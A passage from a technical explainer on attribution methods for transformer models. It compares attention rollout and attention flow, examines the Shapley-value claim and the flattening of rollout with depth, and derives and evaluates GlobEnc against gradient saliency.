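The two scores sum to 1.3 because each calculation assumes that the whole network is available to one word. Flow gives the most information that could have come from each word, while rollout gives the amount that would have come if information had divided in proportion to the weights. A word's flow score is never below its rollout score, since the rollout amounts also stay within the capacities. Abnar and Zuidema found that flow tends to spread its scores over a set of important words, while rollout is more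 focused. Flow is also much slower to compute. They estimate that doubling the length of a text makes rollout take 4 times as long and flow 16 times as long.

### Agreement with blanked-out words and gradients

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on 2,000 sentences from the verb task. They computed leave-one-out scores by replacing each word in turn with an unknown-word token. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare how these scores and the attention scores ranked the words, and did the same with gradients. The table gives the mean correlation for scores that trace the [CLS] vector at each layer back to the input.

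| Scores | Compared with | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Blanking out | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | Blanking out | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | Blanking out | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Raw attention | Gradients | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
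| Rollout | Gradients | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Flow | Gradients | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout raised the correlation with blanking out from 0.29 to 0.71, a large improvement over the heatmap people would usually draw. But in this model, the first layer's raw attention ranked the words almost as well as rollout over all six layers. Its correlation was 0.69 with blanking out and 0.53 with gradients, compared with 0.71 and 0.54 for rollout. First-layer weights apply to vectors that attention has not yet mixed, so this result supports the explanation that mixing makes later weights misleading.

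The fall from 0.69 to 0.32 in the first layer is odd, because rollout differs from raw attention there only by the residual correction. This correction halves the [CLS] token's weight on every other token and raises its weight on itself, which cannot change how the other tokens rank against each other. The fall presumably comes from including [CLS] itself in the ranking.

The results were much weaker for DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT and fine-tuned on film-review sentiment. Over 100 sentences, the correlation with gradients in the last layer was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. For raw attention in the first layer, it was 0.12. Abnar and Zuidema call all these correlations very low. The verb-number task may have been unusually easy for methods that trace where information came from, because verb number usually depends on a single noun.

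High scores also don't show which way a word pushed the decision. In one sentence, the subject was "article" and the last word before the verb was "systems". The model correctly predicted a singular verb. Rollout and flow both gave relatively high scores to "article", which supports a singular verb, and to "systems", which supports a plural one. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because their methods make many simplifying assumptions.

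### The Shapley claim

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, offered a theoretical reason to prefer flow. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who produced it together. Let $v(S)$ be the payoff that a group $S$ produces. Players join one at a time in some order, and each receives the amount by which the payoff rises when they join. The Shapley value of player $i$ is the average of this amount over all $n!$ orders:

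$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\right]$$

where $P_i^R$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in the order $R$. The shares add up to the whole payoff. A player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and two players who always make the same difference get equal shares.

These properties would be useful in an explanation. For example, if either of two words is enough to produce a prediction, the Shapley value divides the credit between them, whereas leave-one-out can give neither any credit.

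However, the guarantees apply only to the chosen payoff. To explain a prediction, the natural payoff is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky instead use the total flow through the attention network. They compute the flow once for the whole text and hold it fixed, so removing a token removes only the flow through it. Each token therefore adds the same amount regardless of the order in which tokens are added, and that amount is its Shapley value. This argument holds only if all the players come from the same layer, because otherwise blocking a token in one layer would affect the flow through tokens in another.

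This proves very little about flow in particular, because any fixed list of scores consists of Shapley values if the payoff is defined as the sum of the scores of the tokens present. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky state that raw attention weights and rollout scores cannot be Shapley values for any payoff, unless all tokens receive equal attention. But their proof of this assumes that when a token is absent, the attention it received passes to the other tokens, whereas their proof for flow keeps everything fixed.

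They also overlooked a problem that Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) pointed out in *Generalized Attention Flow*. A network can have many maximum flows, and the amount passing through each token may differ between them. In the two-word example, the maximum total flow between the first position and both words together is 1. The first word's share can be anything from 0.35 to 0.65, and the rollout scores of 0.485 and 0.515 are one possible division.

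*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) avoids this ambiguity by using a different payoff, the sum of each token's own maximum flow. The table shows the example under both payoffs and under a third that recomputes the maximum flow for each group of words.

| Payoff of a group of words | First word | Second word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow through the group in one fixed maximum flow | 0.35 to 0.65 | The remainder | 1 |
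| Sum of each word's own maximum flow | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| Maximum flow recomputed for each group | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht solve this by adding a penalty that grows as the flow through a pipe approaches its limits. The problem then has exactly one solution, and they prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values. In some versions they also replace the capacities with gradients of the model's output with respect to the attention weights, or with those gradients multiplied by the weights. This brings the output into the calculation, but the payoff that the Shapley values divide is still a flow.

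The total flow between [CLS] and the input words is always 1, because the capacities leading from each position to the layer below sum to 1. It is the same whether the classifier is 51% or 99% sure, so it cannot reflect the model's confidence, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say their payoff does. They acknowledge that the payoff does not reflect whether a prediction is correct.

They also suggest that zero flow from a token at some layer would mean the model had already extracted all the token's information about the label. But softmax weights are never exactly zero, so zero flow does not occur. The Shapley result therefore provides no evidence that attention flow explains a model's decisions.

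### Flattening with depth

Rollout also has a problem in deep models because its rows become more alike as layers are added. Each new row is a weighted average of the previous rows, so the new rows differ from one another less than the previous ones did. In the example, the scores for the first word are 0.8 and 0.1 after one layer, a difference of 0.7. After two layers they are 0.485 and 0.275, a difference of 0.21. Stacking the same pair of layers three times would reduce the difference to about 0.009.

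Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, analysed this effect with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is the total variation distance between the two most different rows:

$$\kappa(R) = \max_{i,j}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} |R_{ik} - R_{jk}|$$

A coefficient of 0 means all the rows are identical. They trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, using one token per measurement, then averaged the rollout matrices over the test set. The coefficient was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. The models' accuracy hardly changed with depth.

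In the deepest model, rollout gave every position practically the same scores, so the scores cannot show whether one position gathered different information from another. If the same happened in a BERT classifier, the heatmap for [CLS] would look almost the same as the heatmap for a comma.

The shared row can still rank the inputs, because it doesn't have to be uniform. In Biccari and colleagues' trained models, it was clearly less uniform than in models with random parameters. To see whether the ranking reflected the predictions, they compared it with a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values for the model's output. On average, the two methods shared between half and about three quarters of their top six measurements, but the correlation across all 72 measurements was close to zero. Biccari and colleagues use rollout to describe how attention spreads information between tokens, and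 do not regard it as a faithful explanation of the whole model.

*An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (Rola, 2026) gives an example in which the model's own vectors do not become as alike as the flattened rollout suggests. If they did, the flattening might be harmless. In three versions of DINOv2, a family of image transformers trained without labels, the coefficient of the average rollout over 512 images was 0.093, 0.075 and 0.0022, with the lowest figure for the largest version, which has 24 layers. If attention mixed the vectors as rollout describes, all the image patches in that model would end up with nearly the same vector. Yet researchers use these vectors to outline objects and estimate depth at individual pixels, which would be impossible if the patches were indistinguishable.

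Rola concludes that the vectors must stay apart because of what rollout omits (the value projections, normalization and the feed-forward network) or simplifies (the residual share, which it fixes at one half). The residual share alone can have a large effect. In the two-word example, a share of nine tenths would leave a difference of 0.81 between the rows after two layers, instead of 0.21.

### Conflicting results on image transformers

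An image transformer divides a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token, so rollout for [CLS] gives a heatmap over the picture. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested such heatmaps on a 12-layer model that classifies defects on silicon wafers. Their deletion test set pixels to zero and scored heatmaps by the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability. A lower score is better because it means the probability fell sooner.

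They also tested the method on MVTec AD, a set of industrial product photographs, using a pre-trained model fine-tuned to separate good items from defective ones. The table compares rankings for the image transformer used on each dataset. RISE, the method in the last row, hides random parts of the image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the model's output when that pixel is visible.

| Ranking of the pixels | Wafer maps | MVTec AD |
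|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.480 | Not reported |
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Rollout | 0.221 | 0.770 |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |

The wafer figure for last-layer attention is an average over three training runs. Rollout averaged 0.211 over the same runs. The other figures come from single runs.

Rollout did better than last-layer attention on both datasets, which supports combining the layers, but it did worse than RISE. On the wafers, it also did far better than a random order. There is no random baseline for MVTec AD, so we cannot tell whether rollout's score of 0.770 on that dataset was better than chance.

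Jia and colleagues also compared rollout with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap method, which they applied to three other networks. Rollout clearly beat Grad-CAM on the wafers, where Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525 over three runs. On MVTec AD, rollout came last, behind Grad-CAM scores of 0.413 to 0.671. These comparisons are less informative than those in the table because the networks differed, and some may lose confidence more easily than others.

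Rollout's lead on the wafers also depended on how Jia and colleagues removed the pixels. When they blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, rollout's score worsened from 0.221 to 0.693, and only one of the three Grad-CAM combinations did worse. They suggest that blurring a small defect may leave enough of it visible for the model to recognize.

The heatmaps for MVTec AD also show that plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. Of the heatmaps from the four combinations of network and method, rollout's overlapped most with the defects people had marked but had the worst deletion score.

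*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on 1,000 photographs. On ViT-B/16, a standard image transformer, rollout scored −0.023 on faithfulness correlation, which measures whether altering highly scored pixels changes the output more. Every method scored close to zero on every network, and the differences between the 11 methods that work on all eight networks were no larger than chance could explain (p = 0.57). That test did not include rollout, which works only on ViT-B/16, but rollout's low score is still poor evidence against it because the measure could not distinguish between those 11 methods.

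Rollout also scored −0.120 on a related measure of faithfulness, the lowest of the 13 methods on that network, though differences between methods were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The highest-scoring point in its heatmap fell inside a box around the object in 64% of images, compared with 61% for a random point. Rollout did have the most stable heatmaps on ViT-B/16 when the image changed slightly, but Nishankar and colleagues note that they were nearly flat. A heatmap that gives almost every patch the same score can be stable without identifying anything the model used.

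## How GlobEnc computes its scores

Attention rollout represents each layer of a transformer as a matrix of attention weights, treats the residual connection as supplying half of every vector, and multiplies the matrices across layers. GlobEnc also multiplies matrices across layers, but fills them with the lengths of the vectors that tokens contribute to one another, measured after most of the layer's components have acted. The first half of the derivation comes from two earlier papers on vector lengths in BERT. Modarressi and colleagues added the second half of the layer and the combination across layers.

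### The length of a weighted vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured a token's contribution by its attention weight and value vector together. They first combined the value transformation with the output projection. If $W_O^h$ is the slice of the output projection that applies to head $h$, the head transforms the vector $x$ of a token into

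$$f^h(x) = (xW_V^h + b_V^h)\,W_O^h$$

where $W_V^h$ and $b_V^h$ are the learned matrix and bias that produce value vectors. The joint output of all $H$ heads at position $i$ is then a sum with one vector per token:

$$z_i = \sum_j z_{i\leftarrow j}, \qquad z_{i\leftarrow j} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{i,j}^h\, f^h(x_j)$$

The output includes a further bias vector, which is the same for every text. Kobayashi and colleagues left it out because it carries no information about how tokens affect one another. Their method, norm-based attribution, measures the contribution of token $j$ by the length of its vector, $\lVert z_{i\leftarrow j} \rVert$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

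Suppose a single head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their transformed vectors are (0.5, 0) and (0, 4). Multiplying each vector by its weight gives contributions of (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.8), with lengths of 0.4 and 0.8. The second token has a quarter of the first one's weight but contributes twice as much.

Unlike effective attention, norm-based attribution gives a token all the credit when it has all the attention weight. With several heads, the method adds a token's vectors across heads, then measures the length of the sum. If two heads produce opposite vectors for the same token, the vectors cancel, which an average of the attention weights would not show.

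The lengths $\lVert f(x) \rVert$ usually differ less in BERT than in the example. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean, but in the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The two measures disagree most on the separator token [SEP]. Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT's heads often put very large weights on [SEP], yet changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions of masked words. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the transformed vectors of [SEP] are short where its weights are large, so [SEP] generally contributed little despite those weights. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. This supports Clark and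 colleagues' suggestion that a head attends to [SEP] when it has nothing useful to add. Since attention weights must sum to 1, a head can't give every token a low weight, but it can put most of the weight on a token whose vector is close to zero.

BERT also seems to play down common words by giving them shorter transformed vectors. The rarer a word was in BERT's training data, the longer its transformed vector tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.75). Rarity had almost no relation to attention weight (0.06), so a heatmap of weights would not show this pattern.

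Kobayashi and colleagues also compared both measures with human judgements of which words correspond, using a transformer that translates German into English. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest weight under one measure and the longest weighted vector under the other. With the better of two ways of pairing the words, the error rate was 29.8% for weights and 25.0% for vector lengths in the best layer, and 68.5% and 60.4% averaged over all layers. This is mainly evidence of plausibility, because the standard was human judgement.

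### Adding the residual connection

In Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, the same researchers extended the method to the first residual connection and the first layer normalization. The residual connection is simple to include because it is already a sum. It adds the input vector of position $i$ to that position's own contribution and leaves the others unchanged:

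$$z_{i\leftarrow j}^+ = z_{i\leftarrow j} + \mathbf{1}[i=j]\,x_i$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ is 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same position and 0 otherwise.

In the example, if the layer is updating the first token's vector and that token's input vector is (1.6, 0), the contributions become (2, 0) and (0, 0.8). The first token now contributes two and a half times as much as the second, up from half as much.

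### Splitting the layer normalization

Layer normalization is harder to divide among tokens because it acts on their sum. For a vector $y$ it computes

$$\text{LN}(y) = \frac{y - m(y)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $m(y)$ is the mean of the entries, $s(y)$ is their standard deviation, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The learned weights $\gamma$ rescale each dimension, and $\beta$ is the learned offset.

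If $y = \sum_j y_j$, the mean of $y$ is the sum of the means of the $y_j$, so the numerator splits into one term per token. The standard deviation does not split, but it is a single number that the model has already computed for this text, and every term can share it:

$$\text{LN}(y) = \sum_j g_y(y_j) + \beta, \qquad g_y(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

This identity is exact, and $\beta$ is the only term that doesn't belong to a token. Applying it to the attention block gives each token the contribution $\tilde z_{i\leftarrow j} = g_{z_i^+}(z_{i\leftarrow j}^+)$.

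In the example the sum is (2, 0.8), with a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6. If both weights in $\gamma$ are 1 and the offset is 0, the contributions become

$$\frac{(2,0) - 1}{0.6} = (1.67,\,-1.67), \qquad \frac{(0,0.8) - 0.4}{0.6} = (-0.67,\,0.67)$$

The two tokens' vectors add up to (1, −1), the normalized vector. They point in opposite directions, so the second cancels part of the first. Their lengths are 2.36 and 0.94, so a heatmap would show shares of 71% and 29%, as if both tokens had contributed in the same direction. The shares are 167% and −67% when measured along the direction of the normalized vector.

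The opposition is this stark because the example has only two dimensions, and subtracting the mean puts every vector on the line through the origin and (1, −1). In BERT's 768 dimensions, contributions can lie at any angle to each other, but some may still partly cancel, and their lengths would not show it.

An exact split also doesn't measure the effect of removing a token's contribution. Without the second contribution, the sum would be (2, 0), with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the normalized vector would again be (1, −1). The second contribution gets 29% of the credit, but removing it changes nothing. Using only two dimensions exaggerates this effect too, but the cause is general. A contribution that only lengthens or shortens the centred vector has no effect after normalization, because the standard deviation changes in proportion. The split doesn't account for this change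 because it holds the standard deviation fixed.

### How much one layer mixes

With the residual connection and the normalization included, Kobayashi and colleagues could estimate how much of each new vector comes from other tokens. They called this the context-mixing ratio:

$$r_i = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_{j \ne i} \tilde z_{i\leftarrow j} \big\rVert}{\big\lVert \sum_{j \ne i} \tilde z_{i\leftarrow j} \big\rVert + \lVert \tilde z_{i\leftarrow i} \rVert}$$

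The ratio ranges from 0, when the token keeps only its own information, to 1, when everything comes from its context. In the example it is 0.94 / (0.94 + 2.36), or 29%. The table gives the average ratio over all tokens and layers for the Wikipedia passages, measured in five ways. RoBERTa is a closely related model, also trained to fill in masked words.

| What the measurement includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
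|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of weighted vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights with a fixed residual share of one half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Lengths, with the actual residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, with the residual connection and first normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The third row is rollout's assumption, which overstates the mixing by a factor of more than two. Kobayashi and colleagues got similar figures for BERT-base on film-review sentences (18.5%) and for 25 versions of the model trained from different random seeds (17.5% on average). Smaller models mixed more, with a ratio of 37.3% in a two-layer BERT and 14.9% in a 24-layer one. The ratio also varied widely across individual tokens, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base. For [CLS], which matters most to GlobEnc, BERT-base's ratio peaked in the last or second-last layer. These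 models were pre-trained but not fine-tuned for classification, and fine-tuning may change how much [CLS] takes in from other tokens.

Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons why the heads add so little: the transformation $f$ shrinks vectors, and the heads put weight on tokens whose vectors are too short to contribute much. The shrinking explains only a small part of the effect. They estimate that $f$ reduces a random vector to 0.88 of its length in BERT-base, which on its own would lower a ratio of 50% to about 47%. In RoBERTa-base, they estimate that $f$ lengthens vectors by a factor of 1.30, yet that model mixes even less. Weight on short vectors must matter more than shrinking, and averaging vectors that point in different directions probably does too.

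Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the low ratio may explain why other researchers could remove or flatten many attention heads with little loss of accuracy. Context can still matter, because small contributions add up across layers. If each of BERT-base's 12 layers kept 81.2% of a token's own vector, only about 8% of the final vector would have stayed at the same position through every layer. At rollout's ratio, the figure would be 0.03%.

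### The second half of the layer

Modarressi and colleagues also wanted to include what happens to $\tilde z_i$ after the first normalization, since the vector that the next layer receives may differ considerably from it. The split described above also works for the second residual connection and normalization, but the feed-forward network is difficult to include.

The feed-forward network's output is hard to divide among the input tokens because the network applies a non-linear function between its two linear transformations. Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to some entry of a vector, and the function replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum is 1, which the function leaves unchanged. But applying the function to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The function itself doesn't determine how to divide the result of 1 between the tokens.

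Modarressi and colleagues therefore omit the network's output when they divide the layer's output among tokens. With $\tilde z_i^+ = \text{FFN}(\tilde z_i) + \tilde z_i$ and the second normalization's own weights $\gamma_2$, each token's contribution becomes

$$\tilde x_{i\leftarrow j} \approx \frac{\tilde z_{i\leftarrow j} - m(\tilde z_{i\leftarrow j})}{s(\tilde z_i^+)} \odot \gamma_2$$

This is GlobEnc's main approximation. Everything up to this point was exact except for biases and offsets that belong to no token.

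Suppose the feed-forward network in the example outputs (1, −1). The second residual connection then gives (1, −1) + (1, −1) = (2, −2). This vector has a standard deviation of 2, so the second normalization halves both contributions. The table shows the two tokens' contributions through the layer.

| Stage | Token's own contribution | Other token's contribution | Lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vectors | (0.4, 0) | (0, 0.8) | 0.40, 0.80 |
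| First residual connection | (2, 0) | (0, 0.8) | 2.00, 0.80 |
| First normalization | (1.67, −1.67) | (−0.67, 0.67) | 2.36, 0.94 |
| Second residual connection and normalization | (0.83, −0.83) | (−0.33, 0.33) | 1.18, 0.47 |

The final contributions add up to (0.5, −0.5), which is half of the layer's output, (1, −1). The other half came from the feed-forward network, and GlobEnc doesn't assign it to any token.

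By the time a vector reaches the feed-forward network, which GlobEnc omits, it already contains information from several tokens. The network may amplify one token's part and suppress another's. It may also respond to a combination, such as "not" together with "bad", that belongs to neither word alone. One can defend the omission on the ground that the network handles each position separately and so cannot carry information from one token to another, but that does not rule out these effects. The network is also large. In BERT-base, its two matrices hold about 4.7 million weights per layer, twice as many as the attention heads and their output projection combined.

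The paper's title refers to "the Whole Encoder Layer", but Modarressi and colleagues say in the text that they include almost every component. They point out that the feed-forward network, which is left out, still affects the scores through the standard deviation $s(\tilde z_i^+)$, which depends on its output. It also has an indirect influence, because the next layer computes its attention weights and transformed vectors from this layer's actual output, which includes what the feed-forward network added. GlobEnc's scores therefore reflect that a position's vector has changed, but not which words were responsible for the change.

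The second normalization also adds learned scaling weights. A large weight in $\gamma$ lengthens any contribution concentrated in the corresponding dimension, and a small weight in $\gamma_2$ can shorten it again. How much the second normalization matters depends on the rest of the method. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) added it to a related technique that measures contribution differently and found its influence negligible.

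### Multiplying the layers

For every layer $\ell$, GlobEnc now has a matrix $N_\ell$ whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the length $\lVert \tilde x_{i\leftarrow j} \rVert$. It combines them by the multiplication that Abnar and Zuidema introduced with rollout:

$$R = N_L N_{L-1} \cdots N_1$$

GlobEnc doesn't need the step that mixes in a fixed share for the residual connection, because the diagonal of each matrix already includes both residual connections. The [CLS] row of $R$ holds the scores of the input tokens.

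GlobEnc requires only one ordinary run of the model and no gradients. Computing the matrices for GlobEnc and all the simpler weight-based and norm-based methods compared with it took 5 seconds on one graphics card for 256 film-review sentences.

Rollout's rows sum to 1, but the rows of $N_\ell$ need not. Whether GlobEnc rescales them before multiplying determines what remains of the feed-forward network in each layer's matrix. Every entry in row $i$ has the same denominator, $s(\tilde z_i^+)$, so dividing the row by its sum would cancel it. The paper's formula simply replaces rollout's matrices with the matrices of lengths. Modarressi and colleagues mention dividing by row sums only for a variant that combines lengths with rollout's fixed residual share. The script for their online demonstration on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, also passes the matrices to the rollout routine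 without rescaling them. It divides each [CLS] row by its largest entry only afterwards, for display. The paper and the script both indicate that the denominators remain, unless the routine itself rescales the rows.

A hypothetical model with two layers and two words shows the difference this makes. In layer 2, the first position's row is (2, 1). In layer 1, the lengths before division by the standard deviation are (3, 1) for the first position and (1, 3) for the second. The table gives each word's score for the first position in the top layer.

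| Treatment of the layer-1 rows | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| Not rescaled, both standard deviations equal to 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Not rescaled, first position's standard deviation equal to 3 | 3 | 3.67 |
| All rows rescaled to sum to 1, either case | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Without rescaling, a larger standard deviation at one position reverses the ranking. A feed-forward network that adds a long vector usually increases the standard deviation at its position. The words that position drew on then get less credit, even though the network's output may contain information about them. In the last layer, all [CLS] scores have the same denominator, so that layer's feed-forward network doesn't affect the ranking.

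Because GlobEnc leaves the rows as they are, it also does not reproduce the measured mixing ratio, and it may give context considerably more weight. When contributions point in different directions, their separate lengths add up to more than the length of their sum. Suppose a token's own contribution has a length of 2, and 20 other tokens each contribute a vector of length 0.1, all at right angles to one another. The sum of those 20 vectors has a length of only about 0.45, so the mixing ratio is 18%. But their separate lengths add up to 2, so they get half the total in GlobEnc's row. The real discrepancy is probably smaller than in this example, because vectors within one sentence tend to be similar in BERT.

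Multiplying lengths also assumes that a later layer passes on all the information in a vector equally. For example, a position's vector might be the sum of (1, 0) from one word and (0, 1) from another, and the next layer's value transformation might keep only the second entry. Only the second word's information moves on, but GlobEnc gives both words equal credit because it replaces each vector with its length before combining the layers.

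GlobEnc's scores measure each word's contribution to the final [CLS] vector, not to the decision itself, because the formulas leave out the classification layer. Replacing that layer with one that reversed every prediction would leave the heatmap unchanged. A word may also score highly because it adds a long vector to [CLS], even if the classification layer ignores that vector.

This matters when the scores are used to decide which words to delete. In *FRUGALPROMPT*, Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025) ranked the tokens of a prompt with GlobEnc in BERT and deleted the lowest-ranked ones before passing the prompt to a larger language model. Their theoretical guarantee assumes that the harm from deleting a token is at most a constant times its score. They say GlobEnc is designed to provide this property, but nothing in its derivation does. If every score is positive, some constant will be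 large enough for a given set of texts, but the guarantee may then be too loose to be useful. When they kept 80% of the tokens, the accuracy of Llama-3 8B fell only from 94.9% to 94.2% on a classification task, but its success rate on mathematical reasoning fell from 78.6% to 50.0%. Because Llama-3 is not the model that produced the scores, these results test whether the ranking is useful, not whether it is faithful to BERT.

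### The algorithm and what each step discards

1. **Run the model once** on the text and record the attention weights, the vectors and the standard deviations in every layer. GlobEnc takes the weights as given, so a word gets no credit for influencing how much attention other words receive.
2. **Add up each token's weighted vectors** over the heads of a layer, after the value transformation and output projection. This leaves out the output bias.
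3. **Add the position's input vector** to its own contribution. This step discards nothing.
4. **Split the first normalization** into one term per token. This drops the learned offset and treats the standard deviation as fixed, although it would change if a token were missing.
5. **Apply the second residual connection and normalization** to each term. This drops another offset and the feed-forward network's output, which affects only the shared denominator.
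6. **Replace each contribution with its length.** The directions disappear, and with them any sign that contributions cancel.
7. **Multiply the matrices of all layers.** This ignores which parts of a mixed vector the later layers use.
8. **Take the [CLS] row** as the scores of the input tokens. This leaves out the classification layer, so the scores cannot show which class a word supports.

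## GlobEnc's evidence: agreement with gradients

GlobEnc leaves out parts of the model, so its derivation alone cannot show whether its scores are accurate. Modarressi and colleagues tested the scores against gradients and found that they agreed far better than attention rollout's did. This is good evidence that the components GlobEnc adds to rollout matter, but weaker evidence that GlobEnc is faithful, because gradient scores can also be wrong.

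### The comparison

Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on three classification tasks. SST-2 consists of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, MNLI of sentence pairs like those in SNLI, and HateXplain of posts for training hate-speech detectors. For each text in the validation sets, they compared the [CLS] row of GlobEnc's combined matrix with the saliency scores

$$\text{Saliency}_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial e_i} \odot e_i \right\rVert$$

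where $y_c$ is the model's score for the correct class and $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. They measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation. For a text of $n$ tokens without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between token $i$'s ranks under the two measures.

The table gives the mean correlation for GlobEnc and seven simpler versions. All eight multiply the matrices of the 12 layers and differ only in what each matrix contains.

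| Contents of each layer's matrix | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, residual share fixed at one half (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths, residual share fixed at one half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
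| Vector lengths, actual residual connection, first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement over rollout comes from two changes. On SST-2, replacing attention weights with vector lengths raises the correlation from −0.24 to 0.48, and replacing the fixed residual share with the actual residual connection raises it to 0.73. Adding both normalizations and the second residual connection completes GlobEnc and raises the correlation to 0.77. This last step adds only 0.03 to 0.06 across the three datasets.

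Which of the two main changes matters more depends on the dataset. On HateXplain, correcting the residual share while keeping the attention weights raises the correlation from 0.13 to 0.53, higher than using vector lengths with a fixed share does. However, this version still uses GlobEnc's vectors to set the residual share for each token.

The averages also hide variation between texts. GlobEnc's correlation had a standard deviation of 0.12 on SST-2, 0.09 on MNLI and 0.17 on HateXplain.

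Modarressi and colleagues repeated the comparison with BERT-large and with ELECTRA, a model with a different pre-training objective.

| Contents of each layer's matrix | BERT-large: SST-2, MNLI, HateXplain | ELECTRA: SST-2, MNLI, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, residual share fixed at one half (rollout) | −0.25, −0.48, −0.21 | −0.37, −0.24, 0.01 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual connection | 0.77, 0.66, 0.73 | 0.54, 0.54, 0.44 |
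| Vector lengths, actual residual connection, first normalization | −0.07, −0.35, 0.06 | −0.24, −0.16, −0.07 |
| GlobEnc | 0.83, 0.77, 0.76 | 0.64, 0.68, 0.47 |

GlobEnc again had the highest correlation in every column, so the result does not depend on one model. The last step also raised the correlation more here, by up to 0.11 for BERT-large and 0.14 for ELECTRA. But GlobEnc agreed less with gradients in ELECTRA, especially on HateXplain.

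### Why one normalization makes the scores worse

Adding only the first normalization lowers the correlation on SST-2 from 0.73 to −0.21, although it brings the analysis closer to what the layer computes. Modarressi and colleagues looked for the cause in the learned weights that rescale each dimension. A few of these weights are outliers, at least three standard deviations from the mean. Where the first normalization has an unusually large weight, the second tends to have an unusually small one, and vice versa. The researchers suggest that the two normalizations partly cancel each other, so including only one distorts the scores.

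Suppose two tokens contribute the vectors (3, 0.1) and (1, 0.5), and the first normalization multiplies the second dimension by 10. Ignoring centring and division by the standard deviation, the contributions become (3, 1) and (1, 5). Their lengths are 3.16 and 5.10, so the second token now ranks higher. If the second normalization multiplies the same dimension by 0.1, the vectors go back to their original values, with lengths of 3.00 and 1.12, and the first token ranks higher again.

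This explanation is plausible, but the correlation between the outlier weights does not prove it. A direct test would be to remove the outlier dimensions from the vectors and check whether the version with one normalization recovers its agreement with gradients.

The collapse also shows that including more of a layer does not always improve an analysis. If leaving out one normalization can reverse the ranking, leaving out the feed-forward network might distort it too. The high correlation with gradients, which pass through that network, suggests the distortion is not severe in these models.

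### Single layers

To check whether the problem with the first normalization also appears within single layers, Modarressi and colleagues needed a gradient score for every pair of positions. They adapted Hidden Token Attribution, a method that Brunner and colleagues had introduced. If $e_j^{\ell-1}$ is the vector at position $j$ entering layer $\ell$ and $e_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ leaving it, the score is

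$$c_{i\leftarrow j}^{\ell} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial e_i^{\ell}}{\partial e_j^{\ell-1}} \odot e_j^{\ell-1} \right\rVert_F$$

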